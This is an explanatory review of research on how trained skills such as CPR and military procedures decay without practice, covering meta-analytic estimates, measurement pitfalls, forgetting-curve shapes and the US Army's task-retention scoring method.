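# Skill decay between rare emergencies: how fast it happens, what prevents it, and what it means for frontier AI developers

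## What skill decay is and how it is measured

Skill decay is the loss of trained skills or knowledge after a period without use. It matters most in jobs where people train for emergencies that seldom happen. For example, a hospital physiotherapist learns cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) on a one-day course, including how deep and fast to press on the chest, when to give breaths, and how to attach a defibrillator. She passes the test that afternoon and receives a certificate, which is evidence only of how she performed that day. A year later, someone collapses near her for the first time since the course. How well she responds in the first minute depends on how well she learned the skill and how much of it she has lost since.

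The time between the last practice or use of a skill and the next test or real use is the retention interval. Hers is a year. Losses over intervals of that order can be severe: Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation that pools results from 457 sources, cites a 2014 study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support test two years after certification. (A pass rate is a crude measure, though. From the 5% alone nobody can work out whether the other 95% had forgotten nearly everything or had slipped just below the pass mark.)

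### Factual knowledge and procedural skill

Psychologists distinguish declarative knowledge, which is what a person can state, such as the recommended rate of chest compressions, from procedural skill, which is the ability to carry out a task. Someone can have either without the other. A physiotherapist may recite every step of CPR and still press too shallowly. Conversely, *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a review of research on training by the US National Research Council, points out that highly practised people often cannot describe what they are doing, and may have to watch themselves ski before they can tell a friend how to do it.

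Researchers disagree about how much to include under "skill". The National Research Council counts programming a computer as a procedural skill, along with parachuting and sending Morse code. Tatel requires a physical action, so reciting the steps aloud or ticking the right box does not qualify. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is much broader and includes studies of people memorising nonsense syllables. The average rates of loss from these reviews are therefore not quite comparable.

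"Procedural" means something different when it describes a task rather than a skill. A procedural task, such as an emergency shutdown or stripping a rifle, is done as a series of separate steps. Riding a bicycle takes procedural skill, but it is not a procedural task because it isn't done in separate steps.

### From Ebbinghaus to the military reviews

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first experiments on forgetting in 1885, in which he memorised and later relearned nonsense syllables and stanzas of poetry. Twenty years later, Edgar Swift extended this work to physical skills. He trained two people to juggle for 42 days and tested them monthly afterwards. He then taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped typing for just over two years, and spent 11 days retraining. Hill tested his own typing after 25 years without practice and again after 50, when he was past 80.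 From the late 1940s, much of the research had military or aerospace uses. Gawron (2019), in *The Doing*, a review of this research, describes experiments on target tracking, missile control panels, instrument flying and simulated lunar landings, and explains that the military was interested because soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their whole careers. Many reviews for military and space planners appeared in the 1970s and 1980s. In the most ambitious of these, published in 1987, Marshall Farr complained that the field had no common measure of how much people learned or how fast they forgot.

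In 1998, Arthur and colleagues addressed part of that complaint with a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. They converted 189 results from 53 articles to a single scale, the effect size *d*.

### The standard study

In a typical retention study, researchers test the trainees before training, if they can, and then train them until they reach a criterion. The criterion may be one run without errors or, as Rigg and Gray required of American soldiers in 1981, three in a row. Researchers test the trainees again at the end of training and repeat the same test after a retention interval, during which the trainees ideally do not perform the task. Some researchers then retrain everyone to the original criterion and count how much practice it takes.

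Several choices in this design affect how much decay a study finds. One is the choice of criterion, which the National Research Council calls quite arbitrary. Another is the form of the test. Recall tests, which require trainees to produce the answer or action themselves, usually give lower scores than recognition tests, which let them pick it out from alternatives. The setting also matters, because people remember more when the surroundings resemble those in which they learned. The National Research Council gives the example of a worker who learns to repair a pump in a nuclear power plant and first does so months later, on a slightly different pump, in the heat. This repair tests *transfer*, the use of a skill in changed conditions, as well as retention, and real emergencies nearly always involve some of both.

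Most studies also test people one at a time, although teams carry out hospital resuscitations. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2025) describes research on decay in whole teams as very limited.

### A worked example

Suppose 40 hospital staff take the CPR course, and an assessor scores each of them from 0 to 100 on a manikin. These scores are invented:

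| Test | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 15 |
| End of training | 75 | 15 |
| One year later | 57 | 15 |

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average. The acquisition gain, the improvement from before training to the end of it, is 75 − 30 = 45 points. Over the year the group loses 75 − 57 = 18 points.

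To compare this with a study that timed soldiers assembling a rifle, a researcher needs to get rid of the points. The effect size *d* does so by dividing the difference between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, a combined figure for the spread at the two tests. Here both spreads are 15, so the pooled figure is 15 as well:

*d* for retention = (57 − 75) / 15 = **−1.2**

*d* for acquisition = (75 − 30) / 15 = **3.0**

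A negative *d* means the group lost skill. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −1.2 after a year means the average staff member scores about the same as the 12th-lowest person in a freshly trained group of 100.

The share of the gain that was lost is 18 / 45, or 40%. Dividing the two effect sizes (1.2 / 3.0) gives the same answer. Tatel used essentially this method to convert pooled effect sizes into a share of the original gain.

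Both figures are useful. Staff at a second hospital might already know some CPR and start at 57. If they also reach 75 and fall back to 57 after a year, their *d* for retention is also −1.2, but they have lost the whole benefit of the course. *d* also depends on the spread of scores. If the first hospital's scores had a standard deviation of 9 at each test, the same 18-point drop would give a *d* of −2.0, although nobody's CPR would be any worse.

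Testing the same people twice creates a more technical difficulty. People who score well the first time tend to score well the second time, so their changes vary less than their scores do, and dividing by the spread of the *changes* gives a larger *d*. In Tatel's simulations, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two tests, the pooled formula above gave an average *d* of −1.07, and a common conversion based on the changes gave −1.62. Tatel used the pooled formula for the main analysis, mostly because that was what the published data allowed, and kept the other results separate. Values of *d* from different papers may not be comparable if the papers used different formulas.

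Relearning savings measure how quickly a skill comes back, which neither *d* nor the share of the gain lost covers. They are the practice saved when someone relearns a forgotten skill, compared with learning it the first time. If the hospital staff needed ten practice rounds to reach 75 originally and four to get back there a year later, they saved six rounds out of ten, or 60%. Gawron quotes a 1972 review by Gardlin and Sitterley which found that people typically regained their old level in fewer than half the original number of trials, which means savings of more than 50%.

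Savings can also remain after conscious memory is gone. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologist Richard Atkinson relearned word sequences from his own dissertation experiments 67 years later. He did not realise he had seen them before, but he relearned the words considerably better in their original order than in a scrambled one.

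### What distorts the measurements

Quick relearning helps the trainee but makes skill decay harder to measure, because it begins during the retention test itself. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who takes ten putts after a long break. The first misses by more than two feet and the other nine stop within six inches of the hole. The average looks fine, but it hides the poor first putt. In an emergency the first attempt can matter most, since a rescuer who performs the first minute of CPR badly may lose the patient even if the skill then returns. Tatel therefore used only the first trial of each retention test where that result had been published, but often only an average was available.

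The effect may be large. Of the 1,352 retention results that Tatel collected, 378 were positive, meaning that people did better after the break than at the end of training. Most of these came from breaks of a week or less, when the test may have served as more training. But 122 came from longer breaks, and it is unlikely that so many groups improved without practice. *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) reports a direct demonstration, in which 150 people learned four tasks, including two air traffic control simulations, and returned after a month. Different ways of measuring and analysing their scores led to biased conclusions about decay, especially where relearning was involved.

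People may also practise during the interval. A medical student waiting for a retest may have access to a simulator, or may spend a few weeks on a ward where the procedure comes up. An earlier retest is also practice, so if researchers test the same group at six and twelve months, the first test may raise the second score. Researchers can account for this by using three groups, one tested only at six months, one only at twelve, and one at both, but few do. Mental rehearsal is even harder to rule out. Arthur and colleagues' 1998 review excluded studies that used it, but researchers can't stop participants from going over the steps in their heads. Any unrecorded practice makes decay look slower than it would be for someone who didn't practise at all.

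Finally, people can trade speed for accuracy. Someone who feels rusty may slow down to avoid mistakes. Her skill will then seem intact if the researcher counts only errors and badly decayed if the researcher counts only time, and both conclusions are wrong. A single score that combines time and errors doesn't fix the problem, because a change in strategy can still look like a change in skill. Tatel found 69 studies that reported speed and accuracy separately, and the losses on the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.16). Instructions also affect the tradeoff, since trainees told to be quick will make different choices from trainees told to be careful, and those choices may change after a year. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the journal article that grew out of the dissertation, estimates that unused skills lose half of the original gain in roughly 6.5 to 13 months,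 depending on whether researchers measured accuracy, speed or a mixture.

Relearning and unrecorded practice both bias the published estimates of decay downwards, while the speed–accuracy problem can bias them in either direction. Tatel thinks the estimates are, on balance, more likely to be too low than too high, which seems right for anyone concerned with the first attempt after a long break.

### Events with and without warning

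The first attempt matters more when an event comes without warning. A physiotherapist responding to a cardiac arrest has to rely on whatever skill she has at that moment, so the relevant measurement is the score on the first trial of a retention test, before any relearning.

Arthur and colleagues note that military reservists may get formal training only once or twice a year, and that the armed forces expect them to need little or no refresher training when called up. Whether that expectation is sound depends more on how long reservists take to get back to standard, and whether the call-up leaves them that much time, than on how badly they perform at first. The relevant measure for reservists is therefore relearning savings.

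The invented hospital shows how far apart the two answers can be. With a morning's notice, the staff could do their four practice rounds and perform at 75 in the emergency, but without notice they would perform at 57.

Many jobs involve both planned events and unexpected ones. A lunar crew knows when it will land and can rehearse up to the day before, but if an engine develops a fault on the way down, the crew must rely on whatever it has retained from training.

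## How fast unused skills are lost

Three meta-analyses, from 1998, 2010 and 2025, estimate how quickly people lose skills they don't practice. Only the 1998 and 2025 analyses cover breaks longer than six months, and both estimate an average loss of a little over one standard deviation after about a year. Their estimates for the first week differ much more, and the shape of the decline is still uncertain.

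### The 1998 and 2010 estimates

For their 1998 meta-analysis, Arthur and colleagues read 270 articles and kept about a fifth of them. Those articles contained 189 results, and they removed 11 as outliers. Laboratory studies supplied 88% of the remaining 178.

In their abstract, Arthur and colleagues give losses ranging from a *d* of −0.01 immediately after training to −1.4 after more than 365 days. It would be natural to picture a steady decline between those two points, but their results for the separate intervals look quite different:

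| Time without practice | Results | People | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 day | 3 | 45 | +0.02 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 3,325 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 680 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 766 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 2,656 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 302 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 670 | −1.03 |
| Over 365 days | 3 | 275 | −1.27 |

People tested one to three months after training had lost less, on average, than people tested within the first week. Skills don't recover without practice, so the ups and downs almost certainly arise because the studies in each row used different tasks, tests and trainees. Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between interval length and *d*, but they calculated it from only these eight averages.

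The top and bottom rows contain three results each, so the range in the abstract has very little behind it. Nor do its two ends match the table. The −1.4 is closer to the figure for 91 to 180 days than to the −1.27 for more than a year. (Arthur and colleagues also misdescribe the −1.4 in their discussion, as a fall to less than 92% of people's earlier performance. If scores follow a bell curve, it actually means that the average person would now score below about 92% of a freshly trained group.)

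The loss of a full standard deviation within a week also looks doubtful, at least for physical skills. Tatel applied the 1998 method to studies from the same period, but kept only tasks that required a physical action. On measures of accuracy, the average loss after a week or less was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 in Arthur and colleagues' analysis. Tatel suspects the difference comes from tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may forget much faster than something like CPR. The estimates for six months to a year were nearly the same (losses of 1.12 and 1.03), although Tatel had only six results for that interval. For more than a year, Tatel found a much larger loss, 2.51, from seven results.

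*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) included only studies relevant to training in organisations. Its 111 results, from 35 manuscripts, gave an average *d* of −0.38, less than half the overall average of −0.95 in the 1998 meta-analysis. According to Tatel, the two analyses had only eight articles in common, so they drew on mostly different evidence.

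Wang found almost no loss within a day (−0.08) and losses of 0.24 to 0.84 after longer breaks, with no clear linear relationship between the length of the break and the amount of decay. But in a regression that also accounted for the kind of task, Wang did find more decay after longer breaks. Tatel also points out that none of Wang's results came from a break of more than 180 days. If a skill fades over a year or two, studies that stop at six months will measure only the early part of the decline, which differences between tasks can easily hide.

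The overall averages of −0.38 and −0.95 aren't much use for planning training. Each one mixes breaks of a few hours with breaks of several months, so neither is a rate of loss.

### The 2025 estimate

The main aim of *Procedural skill retention and decay*, the 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, was to estimate how fast skills decay. The analysis covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. Arthur and colleagues had sorted their retention intervals into eight unequal groups. The 2025 analysis instead uses meta-regression, which fits a line relating *d* to the retention interval in months across all the results at once, giving more weight to more precise studies.

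Skill loss grew by 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by 0.06 on measures of speed and measures that combine the two. The difference may be due to chance, since the dissertation's margins of error overlap. People lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months on accuracy, 13 months on speed and 11 months on the combined measures.

The monthly rate isn't enough to work out the expected loss, because the fitted line does not start at zero. In Tatel's dissertation, which uses nearly the same data, the line for accuracy starts at −0.25 and falls by about 0.078 a month:

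expected *d* = −0.25 − 0.078 × months

For a break of six months this gives −0.25 − 0.47, or −0.72. The table shows the results for four intervals. The third column is the loss divided by the average gain from training, which was 1.49 standard deviations for accuracy. The last column shows how many trainees would still pass a test if 84% passed it at the end of the course (a pass mark one standard deviation below the average), assuming that scores follow a bell curve and their spread doesn't change.

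| Time without practice | Expected *d* for accuracy | Share of training gain lost | Share who would still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.33 | 22% | 75% |
| 3 months | −0.48 | 32% | 70% |
| 6 months | −0.72 | 48% | 61% |
| 12 months | −1.18 | 79% | 43% |

The starting point of −0.25 makes the half-life of a skill much shorter. Half of the gain in accuracy is about 0.75 standard deviations. If 0.25 is lost at the outset, the remaining 0.5 takes a little over six months to disappear, which agrees with the published figure. The monthly rate alone would give nearly ten months.

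Speed appears to last twice as long as accuracy partly because trainees improved more in speed to begin with (1.89 standard deviations, against 1.49 for accuracy). Mixed measures had the largest initial drop of the three (0.58) but also the largest gain (2.47). Over 80% of the mixed results came from medical and dental tasks, so the differences between the three half-lives may partly reflect differences between jobs.

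These are averages, and results vary widely between studies. The length of the break explains only about 14% of the variation in accuracy loss. After accounting for chance, Tatel estimates that the true losses in different studies still have a standard deviation of 0.65 around the loss predicted from the length of the break. For a six-month break, that implies that about two-thirds of studies would have a true *d* between −0.07 and −1.37, a range that runs from almost no loss to nearly the whole of an average training gain. A training manager therefore can't predict very well how her staff would do from the length of the break alone.

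Some of this variation comes from the tasks. Accuracy declined faster on laboratory tasks, which supplied a third of the accuracy results, than on real-world ones, so the overall rate may overstate how fast accuracy declines in many jobs. The average also hides differences between people. A group in which everyone has slipped a little can have the same *d* as one in which a few people have forgotten nearly everything, but only the second group includes someone who would be dangerous in an emergency.

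### The shape of the forgetting curve

A straight line is only one way to describe forgetting. Let *R* be the share of the training gain that remains after *t* months without practice. Three common formulas are:

- Linear: *R* = 1 − *kt*
- Exponential: *R* = *e*^(−*kt*)
- Power law: *R* = (1 + *t*)^(−*b*)

The constants *k* and *b* set the speed of forgetting. On a linear curve, people lose the same amount every month until nothing is left. On an exponential curve, they lose the same fraction of what remains each month, so the monthly loss shrinks as the skill does. On a power law curve, that fraction also shrinks over time, so the curve starts steeply and then flattens out.

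The next table shows how much these curves can differ. The constants (0.077, 0.107 and 0.344) are chosen so that half the gain remains after 6.5 months on each curve.

| Months without practice | Linear | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 90% | 79% |
| 3 | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| 6.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 13 | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 26 | 0% | 6% | 32% |

If skills follow the power law, people lose a fifth of the gain from training within a month, and a refresher at six months comes after most of the loss. However, they would still have about a third of what they learned after two years without practice. If skills follow the straight line, people lose little after a month without practice but lose the whole gain after thirteen months.

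Earlier reviewers had suggested that skill falls quickly and then levels off, and Arthur and colleagues had planned to test this. They gave up because their data were so far from a bell curve, with most intervals short and a few very long. Regression doesn't require the variables themselves to follow a bell curve, so that alone didn't rule out the test. But only 14 of their 178 results came from breaks of more than six months, so they could not have learned much about the later part of the decline by any method.

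Tatel also tested curved functions, which fitted the speed and mixed results no better than a straight line. A curve fitted the accuracy results better, but it implied that unused skills improve over some stretches of time, so Tatel rejected it and reported the line. The dissertation concludes that procedural skills decline linearly with time.

That conclusion is too strong. The line for accuracy cannot be right at either end. At zero months, before anyone has had time to forget anything, it gives a loss of 0.25. At 24 months it gives a loss of 2.12, which is more than the average gain from training of 1.49 and would leave people considerably less accurate than they were before the course. A line like this can summarize the months in between fairly well even if forgetting doesn't follow that shape.

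The loss at zero might mean that people forget quickly in the first days, as they would under a power law. It might also mean that the first attempt after any break, however short, is clumsy. A separate set of 39 accuracy results, for which Tatel had to use other formulas for *d*, weakly supports the second explanation. The monthly loss in that set was similar, at 0.07, but the line started at only −0.07. Tatel suggests that more of these results may have been averages over several attempts, in which case relearning would have hidden a poor first one. With so few results, though, the difference could easily be chance.

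More studies of the same kind would not settle the question, because a regression across studies does not follow any one skill over time. The data points at one week and at twelve months come from different tasks, taught to different people in different ways. If researchers tend to study quickly forgotten laboratory tasks over days and more durable professional skills over months, the combined curve will look flatter than the curve for any single skill.

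Averaging can even produce a decay curve unlike that of any individual skill. Suppose two skills start at the same level and decay exponentially, one losing half of what remains each month and the other a tenth. Their average falls by 30% in the first month but by only about 10% a month after a year, because almost all that remains by then is the slower-decaying skill. Someone who saw only the averages would wrongly conclude that forgetting is not exponential.

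The data also include few of the long intervals that could distinguish the three curves. Of the 493 retention intervals in Tatel's main data, 44% were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. Tatel left out two studies with breaks of five and ten years because such extreme outliers would have distorted the monthly rate. That was sensible for estimating the rate, but the curves differ most over breaks of several years.

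A better study would train a large group to the same standard on one task, split the group at random, and test each subgroup once after a different delay: a week, a month, three months and so on, up to several years. This would be slow and expensive, and it would show how skill declines over time for only one task.

### Why the real losses may be larger

Of Tatel's 1,352 results, 378 show apparent gains, which suggests that many of the measured losses are underestimates. Whatever made a loss look like a gain in those groups probably also shrank the measured loss in many others, where nobody would notice because the result was still a loss.

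Trading speed for accuracy explains only a few of these gains. Of the 122 gains that came after a break of more than a week, 16 were from studies in which people had become faster but less accurate, or more accurate but slower. Most studies reported only speed or only accuracy, so there may be more such cases among them.

The evidence about practice is stronger. Tatel's main analysis includes both people who occasionally used their skill during the break and people who never did. In studies that mentioned some opportunity to practise, or had already tested the same people once, accuracy declined more slowly, by about 0.06 standard deviations a month. The overall rate of 0.08 is an average across both kinds of study, so people who get no practice probably lose accuracy faster than that. Tatel also thinks it highly likely that some researchers didn't report opportunities to practise that their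 trainees had.

Dropout is another possible cause. In one study, 13,176 people completed the training, 726 came back for the first retention test and 258 for the second. Tatel's method gives results with such uneven numbers an appropriate weight, but it cannot correct for who chose to return. If the people who came back were keener or more confident than the rest, the true loss was larger than the measured loss.

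Publication bias is harder to judge. In most fields, the worry is that journals prefer striking results, which would make the average effect too large. Researchers who evaluate training may instead want to show that it lasted, which would make the average loss too small. Tatel checked for both by comparing journal articles and book chapters with theses, conference papers and technical reports. Average losses were smaller in the journals and books for accuracy (0.35 against 0.53) and speed (0.19 against 0.34), which would be expected if researchers had trouble publishing evidence that their training wore off. For mixed measures, losses were larger in the journals and books, but those studies also had longer breaks. None of the three differences was statistically significant.

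Other checks suggest that publication bias makes the losses look larger than they are. Accuracy losses grew faster with time in journals and books than elsewhere, a statistically significant difference. Some of the largest losses also came from very small studies, a common sign that small studies with unremarkable results have gone unpublished. However, only one of Tatel's two statistical tests for this was significant for accuracy, and neither was for the other measures. Tatel concludes that there is some publication bias, but not enough to change the results much. Since the bias could be pushing the estimates in either direction, it is a much weaker reason than relearning or unrecorded practice to expect larger losses.

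## Why some tasks are forgotten sooner than others

How much skill people lose depends on the task as well as on the length of the break. US Army units can't retrain every soldier on every task, and trainers had been guessing which tasks to refresh. *User's Manual for Predicting Military Task Retention* (Rose, Radtke and colleagues, 1985) gave them a method called the User's Decision Aid. Trainers answer ten questions about a task and add up the points for each answer. The total predicts what share of soldiers will still be able to do the task after up to a year without practice.

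### The ten questions

The rater should know the task well and work from the Army's written description of it. High scores mean slow forgetting.

| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a cognitive aid for the task? | Yes 1; no 0 (go to question 3) |
| 2. How good is the aid? | Excellent 56 (go to question 6); very good 25; marginally good 2; poor 1 |
| 3. How many steps are there? | One 25 (go to question 6); two to five 14; six to ten 12; more than ten 0 |
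| 4. Do the steps have a fixed order? | None do 10; all do 5; some do 0 |
| 5. Does the task have built-in logic? | For all steps 22; most 19; a few 11; none 0 |
| 6. Is there a time limit? | No 40; yes, fairly easy to meet 35; yes, difficult to meet 0 |
| 7. How much thinking does it take? | Almost none 37; simple 28; complex 3; very complex 0 |
| 8. How many facts must the soldier memorise? | None 20; one to three 18; four to eight 13; more than eight 0 |
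| 9. How hard are the facts to remember? | No facts to remember 34; not hard 31; somewhat hard 12; very hard 0 |
| 10. How much motor skill does it take? | None 2; a little 0; a considerable amount 16; a very great amount 3 |

A cognitive aid is a checklist, label or manual that people use during the task so they have less to remember. An excellent aid covers every step in plain language. A soldier who has one needs no other help, so the rater skips the questions about steps. A marginally good aid, which might list what to do without explaining how, scores only 2 points.

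A task has built-in logic if soldiers can tell from the task itself whether they are doing it correctly. Someone changing a tyre will notice a mistake if there are parts left over or the wheel doesn't turn. Safety checks seldom work this way. Rose and colleagues give the example of checking the area behind an anti-tank weapon while dealing with a malfunction. A soldier who forgets this check can carry on without noticing. In 1979 Shields, Goldberg and Dressel found that soldiers tended to forget steps that the previous step didn't prompt, including safety steps.

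Some of the points are odd. Driving a car with a manual gearbox gets 16 points for requiring considerable motor skill, but hammering a nail gets none. A one-step task gets 25 points for question 3 and skips the next two questions, while a task with two to five steps can get 46 points (14 + 10 + 22) from the same three. Adding steps is unlikely to make a task easier to remember, so the higher total is probably a side effect of the skip rules.

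To turn the total into a prediction, the trainer finds the nearest score in a table and reads across to the number of weeks (up to 26) or months (up to 12) since the soldiers last did the task correctly. The entry there is the percentage of soldiers who should still be able to do it. The table assumes they could all do it at the start.

### Two tasks scored

In one invented task, an operator has to shut down a pump in an emergency. The shutdown has eight steps in a fixed order, few of which prompt the next, and the time limit is fairly easy to meet. In a second invented task, an operator has to radio for help using a five-part message with six codes and call signs. The table shows scores for both tasks done from memory, and for the shutdown done with excellent illustrated instructions on the control panel.

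| Question | Shutdown from memory | Radio message from memory | Shutdown with panel instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aid | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| 2. Quality of aid | Skip | Skip | Excellent: 56 |
| 3. Steps | Eight: 12 | Five: 14 | Skip |
| 4. Fixed order | All: 5 | All: 5 | Skip |
| 5. Built-in logic | A few: 11 | A few: 11 | Skip |
| 6. Time limit | Fairly easy: 35 | Fairly easy: 35 | Fairly easy: 35 |
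| 7. Thinking | Simple: 28 | Simple: 28 | Simple: 28 |
| 8. Facts | Two: 18 | Six: 13 | None: 20 |
| 9. Difficulty of facts | Not hard: 31 | Somewhat hard: 12 | No facts: 34 |
| 10. Motor skill | A little: 0 | None: 2 | A little: 0 |
| **Total** | **140** | **120** | **174** |

The shutdown scores 140, which predicts that 36% of people will still be able to do it after four months. The radio message scores 120, and the predicted share is down to 45% after just two weeks. The message has fewer steps than the shutdown, but it loses 24 points on questions 8 and 9 because of its codes and call signs.

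The panel instructions add 34 points to the shutdown's score. *Measuring Learning Transfer and Decay From Initial Skill Training* (Sayala, Carey and Stoloff, 2010) adapted the ten questions for the US Navy and treated a score of 187 as no decay. The instructions close about 70% of the gap between that score and the score for doing the shutdown from memory. A marginally good aid would have added only 3 points if the other answers had stayed the same.

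The predictions look alarming partly because soldiers pass the Army's tests only if they get every step right. Suppose that after four months each operator has an 88% chance of remembering each of the eight steps, independently of the others. Only 0.88⁸, or 36%, would then remember all eight. Nearly two-thirds would fail, although the average operator would have forgotten only about one step. That may take very little retraining to fix, but the forgotten step could be critical in a real emergency.

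Rose and colleagues tell raters to score each task as soldiers would do it in a test, even if they would do it differently in operations, because the method predicts test results. This limits the method's use for emergencies. A real pump failure might leave much less time than the test does, and a time limit that is difficult to meet would lower the shutdown's score from 140 to 105. Even then, the table's prediction for 105 would only cover a harder test, without accounting for fear, noise or uncertainty about whether to shut the pump down at all.

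### How well the predictions held up

The method came out of three years of field trials, reported in *Acquisition and Retention of Soldiering Skills* (Rose, Czarnolewski and colleagues, 1985). In the first year, vehicle mechanics trained on six tasks and repeated them about two months later. They were slower the second time but made less than one error per task on average, and they relearned practically everything within two attempts. They had technical manuals open throughout, which is probably why they forgot so little. This made the trial a poor test of memory, so for the second year the researchers chose tasks that soldiers do without a manual.

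Rose and colleagues trained 165 infantrymen on 18 tasks. After two months the soldiers had lost some skill on every task, but the losses were far worse on mental tasks than on physical ones. None of the soldiers could name the military vehicles they had learned to recognise, and very few could tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones. Between two and four months, performance fell further on most mental tasks and stayed about the same on most physical ones. At six months scores rose sharply on almost every task, but the researchers blamed this on the way the unit had handled the test and didn't analyse those results in detail.

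In the third year, about 140 cannon crewmen learned 22 tasks and were tested every two months. The predictions, based on ten questions that a sergeant could answer at a desk, had a correlation of about 0.90 with how well the soldiers did. That is a very strong result for such a simple method, but there are two reasons to be careful with it.

The researchers tuned the method to fit the data they tested it on. During the second year, they had several people rate the tasks, compared the ratings with the retention results, changed the definitions and weights, and repeated the process several times. They say they developed and validated the finished method on data from the same three groups of soldiers. A method usually does better on the data used to develop it than on new data.

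The predicted percentages can also be wrong even when the correlation is high. If 80%, 60% and 40% of soldiers can still do three tasks, and the method predicts 60%, 40% and 20%, the correlation is a perfect 1.0 although every prediction is 20 points too low. The method seems to have made a similar error in practice. Bryant and Angel, who reviewed it in 2000, noted that soldiers had retained more than it predicted, and that the gap grew with time. They knew of only one study that had compared the predictions with real performance. The method is therefore better for deciding which tasks to refresh first than how many months to wait.

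The Navy version adds less evidence than it might seem to. Sayala and colleagues had panels of senior instructors and other experts rate 99 skills from three Navy occupations, with low scores meaning fast forgetting. The scores correlated at −0.70 with the same panels' opinions about which skills were very likely to decay after six months without use. But an instructor who believes that complicated tasks fade quickly will probably give a complicated task a low score and also predict that it will fade. No sailor took a test, and Sayala and colleagues recommended performance tests as the next step.

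### Skills on a digital command system

By the 2000s, army officers were complaining that soldiers quickly forgot how to use their new digital command systems. The complaint was plausible because using such a system mostly means going through menus in a set order. However, Goodwin (2006), in *The Training, Retention, and Assessment of Digital Skills*, found very little data on how fast these skills fade.

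*The Training and Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operator Skills* (Goodwin, Dyer and colleagues, 2007) reported on 54 infantry captains who took a two-day course on FBCB2, a system for tracking vehicles on a digital map and exchanging messages. They did 13 tasks on the system immediately after the course and did them again eight weeks later with some details changed. None reported using the system in between. They completed 72% of the tasks correctly the first time and 62% the second. They also needed 35 minutes instead of 28, and most tasks took significantly longer.

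The average hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Correct after the course | Correct eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Position and centre own icon on the map | 87% | 63% |
| Create a route | 46% | 26% |
| Create an address group | 74% | 55% |
| Clear logs and queues | 33% | 18% |
| Create and send a free-text message | 85% | 85% |
| Check line of sight | 69% | 72% |

Only the first three changes were statistically significant. The drop for the icon came almost entirely from captains who had forgotten how to put it on the map. Those who got it there could nearly always centre it. Satellite positioning normally places the icon automatically, so even captains who had used FBCB2 in combat had probably seldom done it by hand. The first step was also hard to guess, since it meant pressing a key labelled "Admin" when "Map" would have been a more natural choice. Clearing the logs took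 only five steps, but the screen gave almost no prompts, and Goodwin and colleagues suspect that most people who failed got stuck on the first or second step. Both cases fit the Army's question about built-in logic better than its question about the number of steps.

The system had a help function, but it wasn't a very effective cognitive aid. Captains who used it on the second test got 66% of the tasks right, compared with 79% for those who didn't. It probably didn't make anyone worse, since the captains who needed help were presumably weaker to begin with, but it didn't bring them up to the level of the others. Nearly a third of the captains used it when clearing the logs, yet only 18% of the whole group succeeded at that task.

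In a 1999 experiment, Sanders found much faster losses on an older vehicle system. After 30 days without practice, the number of soldiers who could pass a test on map overlays had fallen by 52%, and the number who could pass a test on text messages by 23%. These soldiers had all passed at the end of training, so they had more skill to lose than the captains, many of whom had never mastered the tasks. They were also new to their system, whereas 72% of the captains had used FBCB2 in combat. Prior experience seems to have helped, since captains who had never used FBCB2 before the course forgot more than the rest. In *Retention of Selected FBCB2 Operating Skills among Infantry Captains Career Course*, a longer report on the same captains, Goodwin, Leibrecht and colleagues (2007) found that the best single predictor of a captain's score on the practical test was his general experience with computers.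 The ten questions do not account for this kind of difference between people.

### Where the evidence conflicts

Reviewers have long held that people forget fixed procedures, such as starting an engine, sooner than continuous control, such as steering. Goodwin traces the idea back to the 1950s and, like many others, supports it with research on pilots. But Arthur and colleagues' 1998 meta-analysis found more forgetting for continuous control (average *d* = −1.04) than for fixed procedures (average *d* = −0.71). These averages come from different sets of studies, though, so the difference may have little to do with the type of task.

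Some of the disagreement may also come from scoring. Researchers can score a procedure by the share of steps that people get right or by the share of people who get every step right (the pass rate). In the pump example, the operators would remember 88% of the steps, but 64% of them would miss at least one. Continuous control tasks have no equivalent pass rate because nobody steers a car perfectly, so researchers usually measure the average error. Reviewers could conclude that procedures are fragile if they look at pass rates, or fairly durable if they look at average scores. The pass rate is more useful for an emergency procedure in which one missed step can be disastrous.

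Arthur and colleagues also found smaller losses on physical tasks (−0.75) than on cognitive ones (−1.15). This agrees with the results for the infantrymen and with the ten questions, on which tasks can score up to 91 points for needing little thinking and no memorised facts. The size of the gap is less certain, because the 1998 analysis included nonsense syllables. The division between physical and cognitive tasks is also crude, because a task such as shutting down a pump involves physically turning valves, but the operator forgets the order in which to turn them.

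The effect of complexity is the least clear. The Army's method gives fewer points to tasks that have many steps or require difficult thinking, but in later meta-analytic work people retained complex tasks better than simple ones. This may be because complex tasks tend to come from real jobs and simple ones from the laboratory. People learning a job may train for longer, care more about the result, and get some practice during the break.

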